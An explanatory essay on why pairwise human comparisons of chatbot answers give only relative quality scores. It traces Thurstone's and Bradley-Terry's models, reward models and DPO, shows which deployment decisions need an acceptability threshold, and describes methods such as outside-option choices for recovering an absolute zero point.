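# Recovering absolute rather than merely relative human judgments of AI output quality

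## What does choosing the better of two answers reveal, and what does it leave out?

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems rely on human judgments of outputs to train the systems and measure how well they do. Most of these judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which a person, the rater, sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. A pairwise comparison is a relative judgment because it sets one output against another. An absolute judgment sets a single output against a standard, such as the minimum quality a user could accept. With enough pairwise comparisons, a statistician can build a finely graded scale of quality, but the scale doesn't show where outputs become good enough. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how judgments relate to the things people judge, ran into the same difficulty in the 1920s, and psychologists have tried several ways around it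 since.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the Thirty Years' War ended. One answer is 1658 and the other is 1848. The rater knows the war ended in 1648 but has to choose one, and picks 1658 because it is at least in the right century. The dataset records the request, the two answers and the rater's choice. The entry would have the same form if both answers had been correct and one had been better phrased.

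### How choices become scores

Almost everyone who trains language models on human preferences uses choices between two answers and keeps ratings of single answers (4 out of 5, say) only as side information, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on the subject. Some companies collect more than a bare choice. Raters for early versions of the chatbot Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But developers usually reduce such ratings to a winner and a loser before training, and even the full scale measures only the gap between two answers, which can be wide when one is terrible and the other is merely bad.

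Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, the network scores both answers, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a rater would pick the first. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the rater's actual choice more probable. The adjustment is large when the network scored the rejected answer higher, and tiny when it already scored the chosen answer much higher. After many thousands of pairs, the network can score answers that no person has read, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

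One choice gives the network very little information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a medical question where a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The choice does not establish how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the rater would have preferred. It takes many choices to narrow these things down, using a method that predates computers.

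### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone, at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that people are inconsistent. A person who compares the same two specimens on different days sometimes reaches a different verdict. Thurstone based his measurements on this inconsistency.

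The argument runs as follows. Each look at a specimen evokes an impression of some degree of excellence, and the impression varies from one look to the next. Over many looks the impressions form a bell curve, whose mean is the specimen's place on the scale and whose standard deviation shows how ambiguous the specimen is. (Thurstone did not take the bell shape for granted. He spaced the scale so that the impressions of one specimen came out bell-shaped, and then it was a matter of experiment whether the same spacing worked for the others.) When a person compares two specimens, two impressions arise, and the higher one wins. The difference between the two impressions varies too, and it also follows a bell curve. The mean of this second curve is the distance between the two specimens on the scale. Its standard deviation combines the two separate spreads:

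spread of the difference = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two specimens, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The first specimen wins whenever the difference is above zero, so its share of wins equals the area under the curve above zero. Thurstone worked backwards from the observed share of wins to the distance between the specimens. He used a table of the normal curve to convert the share into a number of standard deviations, then multiplied that number by the spread of the difference.

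In the simplest case, both specimens have a spread of 1 and the impressions are independent, so the difference has a spread of √2, or 1.41. If the first specimen wins 84% of the time, the table gives a value of almost exactly 1, so the two means lie about 1.41 standard deviations apart. A share of 50% gives a distance of zero, and 98% gives about 2.9. A share of 100% gives no finite distance, because the method estimates distance from how often judgments disagree, and here they never do. Thurstone thought this simplest version fit for "rather coarse scaling" and expected versions with unequal spreads to be more useful.

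Thurstone's law first described one observer who judges the same pair many times. He extended it to a group in which each member judges each pair once, but this required the further assumption that the group's impressions also form a bell curve, which fails if the group splits into camps. Data for training chatbots are even sparser. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. No single pair has a share of wins, so the reward model has to estimate one by pooling choices about similar answers.

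### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula inside most reward models is a close relative of Thurstone's. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose names it carries, rediscovered it in 1952. In the version that reward models use, each answer has a score s, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The 88% follows from the 73% because the model multiplies odds along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each at 2.7 to 1, then A beats C at about 7.4 to 1, or 88%.

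Sun and colleagues explain that, when raters compare a chatbot's answers, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every answer has a true value, that each rater perceives this value with some personal error, and that the difference between a rater's errors on the two answers follows a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped. Using a normal curve instead gives Thurstone's model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice. For example, if answer A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 89% under Thurstone.

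In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) analyzed a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product. Instead of subtracting scores, Bradley gave each variant a positive strength, so that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. (A score is the logarithm of a strength.) The estimated strengths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had tasted the third variant against the fourth, but because tasters had compared both with the other two, the model can predict that the third would win 62% of the time. The strengths add up to 1 only because Bradley required them to. Multiplying them all by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, so they show how the variants compare but not how good any of them is. The second variant won 205 of its 261 comparisons, but it's still possible that no taster would buy it.

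### The missing constant

In the form that reward models use, the same freedom means that any constant c can be added to both scores. Their difference stays the same, because (s(A) + c) − (s(B) + c) = s(A) − s(B). The probabilities therefore don't change, so no number of comparisons can show what c should be.

Suppose that two requests have three answers each, that all six answers have true positions on one scale of quality, and that users would accept any answer above −1.

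| Comparison | First request | Second request | Winner's share in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against middle | 2 against 1 | −3 against −4 | 73% |
| Middle against worst | 1 against 0 | −4 against −5 | 73% |
| Best against worst | 2 against 0 | −3 against −5 | 88% |

Every answer to the first request is acceptable, and no answer to the second is. Yet raters choose between answers in the same percentages for both requests, so nothing in their choices would make a reward model that fits them perfectly score the two sets differently.

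The standard vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how all their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, records only order, so any change that preserves order is harmless. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences also have meaning, but the zero is a convention, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and the only harmless change is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting feet to inches. By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if it works just as well after a constant is added to every number.

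Bradley–Terry scores fail that test. Strictly, they form what Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a difference scale, a type Stevens did not list. The formula fixes the size of a point, but adding the same constant to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Statisticians have long argued over Stevens's scheme, as Velleman and Wilkinson recount in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but the algebra shows that the constant is arbitrary whether or not one accepts the scheme.

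Comparisons can produce a scale with a true zero, but that zero doesn't mark an absolute level of quality. Bradley's strengths, unlike their logarithms, form a ratio scale, and Suppes and Zinnes regard the choice between the two versions as a matter of convenience. But a strength close to zero means only that an item loses almost every comparison, which can happen to an acceptable item if its competitors are excellent.

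Stevens also explained why psychologists seldom worried about true zeros. The human attributes they measure are usually large compared with the differences between people, so nobody needs to define zero intelligence to use an intelligence test. Chatbot answers, however, range from excellent to useless, and even the answers to a single request may include both acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### One constant for every request

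In ordinary preference data, the unknown number can be different for each request, so a developer may not be able to find it once and reuse it.

Bradley required the comparisons in an experiment to be connected, meaning that at least one comparison must link any group of items to the rest. Public leaderboards that compare chatbots easily meet this condition. In one that Sun and colleagues describe, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, and the only thing left undetermined is a single constant that could be added to every score. In training data, however, raters normally compare two answers to the same request, so the answers to each request form a separate group. One can add 5 to the scores of all the answers to one request and subtract 3 from the scores of all the answers to another, and the scores will fit the raters' choices exactly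 as well as before. Zhao makes the same point in the algebra of training, where a term that depends only on the request drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

A reward model can score any answer to any request, but a higher score on one request need not mean a better answer than a lower score on another. A history answer that scores 1.5 need not be better than a poem that scores 0.5. Because a single network produces all the scores, it tends to treat similar requests similarly. But no rater judged the overall level of scores for each request, so that level comes from the network's design and training.

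The missing constants are mostly harmless for the job reward models were built to do, which is probably why they have troubled so few people. In the idealised training step that Zhao analyses, the chatbot's probability of giving each answer is scaled by an exponential of that answer's score, and the probabilities of all possible answers to a request must sum to 1. A constant added to the score of every answer to the same request therefore cancels. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the right order to pick out good ones.

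They also found no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same request, and a theoretical case for comparing answers to different requests. Such comparisons would link the separate sets of scores. If raters could make them sensibly, which would be hard when one answer is a date and the other is a poem, only one unknown constant would remain instead of many.

### Why ask for comparisons at all?

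In a 1952 lecture in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone considered and rejected the method of showing a person one specimen of handwriting and asking how good it was. The person would have to answer in words, and people vary tremendously in their use of superlatives, so one judge might say "excellent" where another would say "not bad". Asking which of two specimens is better avoids the need for such words. The numbers on a rating scale have much the same problem as words.

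A second advantage of comparison is that it removes the effect of a judge's leniency or strictness. Thurstone remarked in 1927 that a judge in a generous mood will see a little more excellence than usual in the first specimen and, for the same reason, a little more in the second. The choice depends only on the difference between the two impressions, so anything that moves both by the same amount cancels out, whether it is a passing mood or lifelong strictness. But whatever the two answers have in common also cancels out, including the fact that both are wrong about the Thirty Years' War. The comparison therefore can't show how good an answer must be for a lenient or a strict rater to accept it.

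### Two separate gaps: the unit and the zero point

Comparisons may fail to supply two things that are easily confused. The first is a shared unit, so that one point means the same amount of quality everywhere. The second is a zero point with a fixed meaning, here the border between acceptable and unacceptable.

A comparison scale takes its unit from the spread in people's impressions. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed using the spread of impressions that one standard specimen evokes, and insisted that no impression on the scale is twice or three times as good as another. If the spread differs between specimens, equal win rates no longer mean equal distances. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gave an example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The judges agree closely about A, less about B and least about C, and each spread is one and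 a half times the one before. B's mean is one A-spread above A's, and C's mean is one B-spread above B's. B then beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B equally often, yet the second distance is one and a half times the first. Thurstone thought equal spread was a safe assumption for metal weights that look alike, but an unlikely one for English compositions.

Chatbot answers are much closer to compositions than to weights. If raters' impressions of poems vary twice as widely as their impressions of short factual answers, then a 73% win rate between two poems represents twice as large a difference in quality as a 73% win rate between two factual answers. The usual reward model cannot allow for this because, in Sun and colleagues' account, it assumes a common unit, with raters' errors following the same curve for every request and every answer. That assumption may be wrong, but it can be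 tested. With enough repeated judgments of connected items, Thurstone's fuller equations can estimate a separate spread for each item.

The zero point is a bigger problem, because comparisons provide no information about it. In 1927 Thurstone used one of the specimens as the origin, though he later looked for a meaningful zero.

A shared unit of quality and a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers have to be established separately. If raters were equally consistent on every request, the unit would be shared, and a developer could establish that the better of two history answers leads the other by as much as the better of two poems leads the worse one. The developer would still not know whether any of the four was fit to show to a user. If raters instead only marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable, the data would show which answers were good enough but not by how much, so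 a barely acceptable answer would get the same mark as a superb one.

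## Which decisions about AI output need more than a ranking?

A ranking is enough to choose which of several answers to the same request to show a user, though even the best answer may be bad. Other decisions also need a unit of quality, so that a developer can weigh a gain on one request against a loss on another, and some need a zero point.

Whether a decision needs a zero point on the quality scale depends mostly on what the developer is choosing between. Comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each request, because the same amount could be added to the scores of all its answers without changing how they compare. If every option includes exactly one answer to every request, these constants add the same total to every option and can't affect the choice. They matter when some options include an answer to a request and others don't, as when the developer can either release an answer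 or hold it back.

### Why training doesn't need a zero

Developers don't let a chatbot simply chase the highest score, because a reward model makes mistakes and the chatbot would learn to exploit them. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the version of the chatbot that existed before this stage of training. For a single request, write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the answer's score. Training aims to maximize

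Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the trained model has moved, and β sets the price of moving.

Zhao proves what the best set of probabilities looks like. Once the chatbot has reached it, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. So r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must come to the same number, k, for every answer, since otherwise it would pay to shift probability toward the answers where it was larger. Rearranging gives

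π(y) = π₀(y) · e^((r(y) − k)/β)

and k takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model's probabilities are therefore proportional to π₀(y) times e^(r(y)/β). If someone adds 5 to the score of every answer to the request, k also rises by 5, so r(y) − k stays the same and so does every probability.

In the earlier table, the first request has acceptable answers scored 2, 1 and 0, and the second has unacceptable answers scored −3, −4 and −5. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 1, then for both requests the trained model gives the best answer 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Training moves the model toward the better answers in both cases, but on the second request the model now usually gives the answer scored −3, which is still unacceptable.

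This calculation needs more than the order of the answers. Doubling the first request's scores to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the best answer's share from 67% to 87%. This kind of training uses the differences between the scores of answers to the same request, and β determines how far those differences move the model from its starting point.

The same constant drops out of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the chatbot on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It relies on reading the formula above backwards, so that the chatbot's own probabilities imply a score for each answer:

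r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + k

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers, A and B:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

Both answers respond to the same request, so their scores include the same constant k, which cancels when the scores are compared. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that sets of scores that differ only by a constant for each request are equally good for training.

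DPO does select one of them, by leaving k out. An answer's implied score is then zero if the trained chatbot gives it exactly as often as the starting model did. This zero is unrelated to whether users would accept the answer. In the example, the implied scores are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 for both requests. The middle answer to the first request scores below zero although users would accept it, and the best answer to the second scores above zero although users wouldn't accept it.

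The cancellation also requires two answers to the same request. When raters judge answers one at a time, as with a thumbs-up button, there is no second score to subtract. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the term that would have cancelled then stays in the equations and must be learned explicitly for each request during training.

### Trade-offs between requests need a unit

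A chatbot is a single network, so a change that improves its answers to one request may worsen its answers to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The chatbot's average fit to the comparisons improved, but its fit to 27% of them was worse at the end than at the start. Training made these trade-offs without any data on which requests mattered more.

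In one illustration, two models answer three requests. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100 points to the developer. Model B improves the spelling or style of the other two answers, and each improvement is worth 0.2 points. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better by 99.6 points overall.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons of answers can always pick the model that the developer likes best. The proof needs two models and two requests. The first model gives the better answer to the first request, and the second model gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first request and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the second request and prefers the second model. Their comparison data are identical no matter how much is collected,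 so any method will recommend the same model to both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

The theorem considers only which answer is better in each comparison, whereas the Bradley–Terry model also uses raters' inconsistency to estimate the distance between answers. But those distances show how reliably people can tell two answers apart, not how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the Bradley–Terry model would score these two improvements as equally large.

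The researchers therefore showed labelers pairs of answers and asked them to choose the better one and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For some of the data, labelers instead valued each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that stating an amount made each pair take about 6–10% longer. The researchers then divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, to put people with different ideas about money on a common scale. One pair, a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message, had a high value of 6.34. Another, two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", had a low value of 0.13.

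The most direct test of the method used pairs of models that differed on only three requests, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Ordinary DPO, which used only the labelers' choices, picked a model they liked at least as well as the alternative in 83.3% of 401 cases. A version of DPO that used the amounts did so in 90.3%. The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases. The version with amounts succeeded in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16, with both counted as successes when a labeler liked the models equally. So the amounts contained useful information about importance, but the choices alone were usually enough to pick a model the labeler liked at least as well as the other.

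The evidence from full-scale training is weaker. In a simulation, training on the size of each preference produced a 50% higher average reward than training on its direction. The simulated labels were exact, so this result shows what perfect measurements of preference strength could achieve. With the human data, a chatbot trained with amounts favored the labelers' preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for one trained without them. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to the pairs that labelers valued most. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that pits a model against GPT-4, training with amounts raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%, but the researchers ran no significance test on the difference.

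Labelers didn't pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. If a labeler exaggerated every amount by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the exaggeration. It wouldn't help if labelers exaggerated more on some subjects than on others, for example by overstating what they would pay for medical accuracy in particular. Labelers also agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of pairs.

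Even perfectly honest amounts would not supply a zero point. A labeler might pay $5 to replace a dangerous answer with a merely useless one, and $5 to replace a good answer with an excellent one. The data would be the same in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general version of this. Two sets of scores, r₁ and r₂, express the same preferences between models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

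where x is the request, a is a positive number that applies to every request, and b(x) can be different for each one. The single a means that all requests share a unit, and the b(x) means that each request keeps its own arbitrary zero. That is enough for choosing between models, which all have to answer every request, but strength of preference can't reveal whether an answer is acceptable.

### Decisions that need a zero

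| Decision | Order | Unit | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the better of two answers to one request | Yes | No | No |
| Train a chatbot with a penalty for leaving the starting model | Yes | Within each request | No |
| Choose between models that do well on different requests | Yes | Across requests | No |
| Add a helpfulness score to a safety score | Yes | Across both scores | No |
| Keep the best 30% of answers to many requests | Yes | Across requests | Shared by all requests, at any level |
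| Release an answer, refuse, or pass the request to a person | No | No | Border of acceptability |
| Stop generating once an answer is good enough | No | No | Border of acceptability |
| Cap a score, or use the lower of two scores | Yes | Yes | A fixed level on each score |

Suppose a developer wants to release only the acceptable answers to the same two requests, which are all three answers to the first and none to the second. The reward model scores each set 1, 0 and −1. A threshold of 0.5 would release the best answer to each request, withholding two good answers and releasing one bad one, for three mistakes in six decisions. A threshold of −0.5 would withhold one good answer and release two bad ones, again making three mistakes. Releasing everything or nothing would also produce three. No threshold does better than tossing a coin, even though the reward model ranks the answers to each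 request perfectly.

The chatbot needs the same threshold to decide whether to refuse a request or pass it to a human expert, because it should do so when none of its answers is good enough. If a wrong answer does much more harm than an unnecessary referral, the developer also needs a unit for weighing the two. A search that stops at the first good answer would go wrong in the same way. With a threshold of 0.5, it would pass over two acceptable answers to the first request while it waited for the best one, and on the second request it would stop at an answer that no user would accept. A search can avoid this problem by stopping when another attempt is unlikely to improve the answer enough to be worthwhile, since that depends only on the expected improvement. But the developer still wouldn't know whether the result was good enough to show the user.

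Filtering data is a less extreme case, because a developer may want only the best part of a large collection, whatever its absolute quality. The scores for different requests must then share a zero, but it doesn't matter where that zero is. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward models do this. It used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores across all requests.

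In one experiment, researchers trained small reward models of two sizes on 5,239 requests, each with four rated answers. One version learned the differences between the four ratings and also their average, while another learned only the differences. On 1,123 new requests, the larger model trained only on differences was slightly better at ordering answers to the same request, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3% for the version that also learned averages. But the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average. The smaller model showed the same pattern. A third version, trained on averages shuffled between requests, also selected worse answers than the version trained on the correct averages, so the improvement came from the correct averages.

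Existing reward models did better at this task than one would expect from the algebra alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six, three of which had learned from pairwise comparisons. The answers the models selected had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection based on the human ratings. All six models selected worse answers when the researchers removed the overall level of each request's scores by subtracting the average score of some separately generated answers, so the levels did contain information about quality.

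The levels were still the main source of error. Each model could have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points by keeping the right number of answers from each request, without changing its rankings within any request. Perfecting the rankings as well would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 points. Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. Some of that rise may be genuine, because the two datasets have different answers and raters, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone. It's also unclear how much chatbots benefit from training on better-selected answers. A preliminary trial found no difference between chatbots trained on data filtered with the levels and those trained on data filtered without them.

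Combining scores can require a fixed zero point even when the developer is only choosing between two answers to one request. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while answer B scores 2 for both. A cautious developer might judge each answer by its lower score, so that great helpfulness can't make up for poor safety. B then wins by 2 to 1. But if the safety scores come from comparisons, adding 2 to both fits the data equally well. A then scores 3 for both helpfulness and safety, B scores 2 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and A wins by 3 to 2. Adding helpfulness to safety would have avoided the problem, because the extra 2 points would raise both totals equally.

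Capping scores also requires more than a ranking. A developer might cap scores at 3 so that a chatbot isn't rewarded for scoring any higher. Scores of 2 and 4 would become 2 and 3, which preserves the ranking. Adding 5 points to both scores before applying the cap wouldn't change their order, but they would then be 7 and 9, and the cap would reduce both to 3.

### The case for relative measurement

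Some researchers accept that pairwise comparisons show how answers relate to one another but not how good each one is. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, argues that this loss is "not merely a weakness", because many preferences are comparative to begin with. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a well-calibrated score, and Li suggests that their comparisons may also be more consistent from one person to the next.

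On this basis, Li measures a model by how often its scores favor the answer that people, or some other authority, have already picked as the better of a pair. About 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the true rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Li tested eight versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 5,120 pairs, scoring each answer by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. Agreement rose from 61% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest one trained to follow instructions.

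These results show that a measure based only on order can be precise and can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. They don't show that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgments, because Li didn't collect any absolute judgments. The measure would also stay the same if every answer in the collection were unacceptable. A developer can therefore use it to check whether a model ranks answers as people do, but not to decide whether to release those answers. Developers can collect both kinds of data. Stating an amount of money added at most a tenth to the time Whitfill and Slocum's labelers spent on a comparison, and answering a question about acceptability might not take much longer.

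### Preferences about all the answers together

Comparisons can also miss people's preferences about how a system behaves across many cases, and adding a unit and a zero point would not fix this. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that some of these preferences cannot be detected from comparisons of single decisions. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that sufficient data on willingness to pay would always identify the best model does not address this problem, because it assumes that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers.

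Their simplest example has two goods and two people, Ann and Ben (the names are added here). Someone who cares only about equality wants Ann and Ben to receive one good each. This person can't usefully say who should get the first good without knowing who will get the second. If Ben gets the second good, Ann should get the first, and if Ann gets the second, Ben should get the first. The two possibilities balance exactly, so equality gives no reason to favor either person. The same is true for the second good.

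Now suppose the person also slightly prefers relatives, and Ann is a relative. That preference always points the same way, so it alone determines the answers. A learner would infer that the person wants Ann to have both goods, which is close to the worst result for someone who cares mainly about equality. Flanigan and Si prove that no analysis of such comparisons could recover how much the person cares about equality, however many questions the person answers. The proof assumes that the opposing considerations balance perfectly and that the person treats all the possible circumstances alike. When the balance is imperfect, comparisons contain some evidence, but an analysis using a standard model can misinterpret it. For example, a person who wants Ann to have slightly more than half the goods may appear to want Ann to have all of them.

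Asking whether giving Ann the first good is acceptable wouldn't solve this, because the answer still depends on who gets the second. A similar problem could arise if a chatbot recommended the same newspaper to everyone. Each recommendation might be acceptable on its own, but a developer who wanted to support a variety of newspapers would object to the overall pattern.

Flanigan and Si also simulated people who had to choose even when they were undecided, and who did so in various ways, such as tossing a coin or favoring the option more like themselves. The rules a learner inferred from these choices lost only 0.5–2.6% of the available benefit on average, but 17–39% in the worst case. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the learner usually needed far fewer questions to work out their priorities. Such reports would still not show whether the answers are acceptable,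 because a rater who can't choose between two answers may think both are excellent or both are useless.

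## Can comparisons be made to yield a zero point?

Comparisons can yield a zero point if some options give a person more things than others. Thurstone worked out how to use this in the early 1950s, with birthday presents as the options, and he and Lyle Jones published the study in 1957 as *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*. Their zero point was the value of receiving nothing.

### One present or two

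Thurstone described the experiment in his 1952 lecture, while it was still running. Several hundred people chose between objects they might get as birthday presents, which gave each object a place on an ordinary comparison scale with an arbitrary zero. They also said whether they would rather have two of the gifts together or a third alone. Thurstone assumed that two gifts together are worth the sum of their separate values, which is enough to locate the zero.

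Suppose the comparison scale puts A at 1.0, B at 0.6, and A and B together at 2.6. Each number differs from the true value by the same unknown constant, k. If the values add, then

(1.0 + k) + (0.6 + k) = 2.6 + k

and k must be 1.0. So A is worth 2.0, B is worth 1.6 and the pair is worth 3.6, while receiving nothing lies at −1.0 on the original scale. The constant no longer cancels because it appears twice on the left, where there are two separate gifts, and only once on the right.

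Adding up the values of an option's parts doesn't fix a zero point if every option has the same number of parts. *A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956) describes an experiment in which people imagined they were employers choosing between job applicants. Each applicant had one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people, and the model makes an applicant's value the sum of the two. Adding 5 to the value of every level of intelligence would raise every applicant's value by 5 and change no choice. At best, the method produces a scale whose zero and unit someone still has to pick. A developer comparing chatbots that all answer every request has the same problem, because every chatbot gives the same number of answers.

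The assumption that the values of gifts add can be partly tested, because each pair of gifts gives its own estimate of k and the estimates should agree. But they would also agree if every pair were worth 0.5 less than the sum of its parts, and every estimate would then be 0.5 too low. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value Part II Subjective Measurement* reported that the experiment had located the zero and shown that the values were additive, but a check by a different method was still worthwhile.

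Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, found a zero point by asking people to choose between lotteries. To see why this works, suppose someone finds gift B exactly as attractive as an 80% chance of gift A and a 20% chance of nothing. If they weigh outcomes by their probabilities, they value B at 80% of A. That agrees with the values above, since 1.6 is 80% of 2.0. Shuford and colleagues measured four of the gifts from the earlier experiment this way and concluded that both methods gave the same zero and unit. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

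The results for food were less clear. Thurstone had expected that people choosing among only four or five objects would show no noticeable diminishing returns, so a second gift would be worth as much alongside the first as it was alone. Gulliksen (1956), in *Measurement of subjective values*, tried to predict how much people liked combinations of foods from how much they liked each food. He compared simple addition, a square-root rule, a logarithmic rule and a rule in which each addition counts for less as the total approaches a ceiling. The last fitted best, but not markedly better than the others. This makes it hard to locate a zero, because the zero depends on which rule is right. If the pair in the example were really worth 3.0 instead of 3.6, it would lie at 2.0 on the comparison scale, and Thurstone's method would give a k of 0.4 instead of 1.0.

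### Why two answers rarely add up

Rearranging the equation gives B's value as the score of the pair minus the score of A alone, or 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6. The method therefore measures B's value as what B adds to A.

This is usually the wrong quantity for two answers to the same request. Someone who wants to know when the Thirty Years' War ended gains nothing from a second correct answer after reading the first, so the method values the second at zero, the same as a blank page. If the second answer instead gives the wrong date, 1658, the user has to find out which date is right, and the pair may be worth less than the correct answer alone.

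Users could sensibly compare combinations of answers to different requests, such as whether a history answer and a recipe together would be worth more than a poem. Lotteries would avoid the need to value answers together, because a user who chooses between a sure answer and a gamble on a better one never receives both. But either method would measure answers against receiving nothing, and a developer may want a higher standard. For example, a vague answer to a legal question may be slightly better than none but still not good enough to release.

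### Letting raters reject both answers

A more direct approach is to make rejection one of the choices. Economists who study purchases have long included the choice to buy nothing, which they call the outside option. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. A rater sees two or more answers and may choose one or reject them all. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) sets out three methods of identifying the missing zero point.

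Their model comes from the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose the rater sees answers A and B. Each has a score, s(A) or s(B), and rejecting both has a score too, s(0). A random error is added to each score, and the rater takes the option with the highest total. Rho and Lee assume that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, so the formula is an extension of the usual one:

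P(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(0))

Adding a constant to all three scores still changes nothing. But one of the three now has a fixed meaning, so it can serve as the zero. Subtract s(0) from every score and write R for the result. Rejection then scores 0, and since e^0 is 1,

P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Dividing the first line by the second leaves e^R(A), which means that

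R(A) = log(P(A) / P(neither))

An answer's score is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses it over rejection. Suppose 50% of raters choose A, 20% choose B and 30% choose neither. A scores log(50/30), or 0.51, and B scores log(20/30), or −0.41. Ordinary comparisons would have given the same gap of 0.92, since A wins 71% of the time among raters who choose one of the two, but they would not have shown that A lies above zero and B below it.

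The model also predicts that raters who saw each answer alone would accept A 62.5% of the time (50 out of 80) and B 40% of the time (20 out of 50). An answer scores zero if raters would accept it half the time, which is a low bar for medical advice. A developer who wants 95% of raters to accept an answer should require a score of about 2.9.

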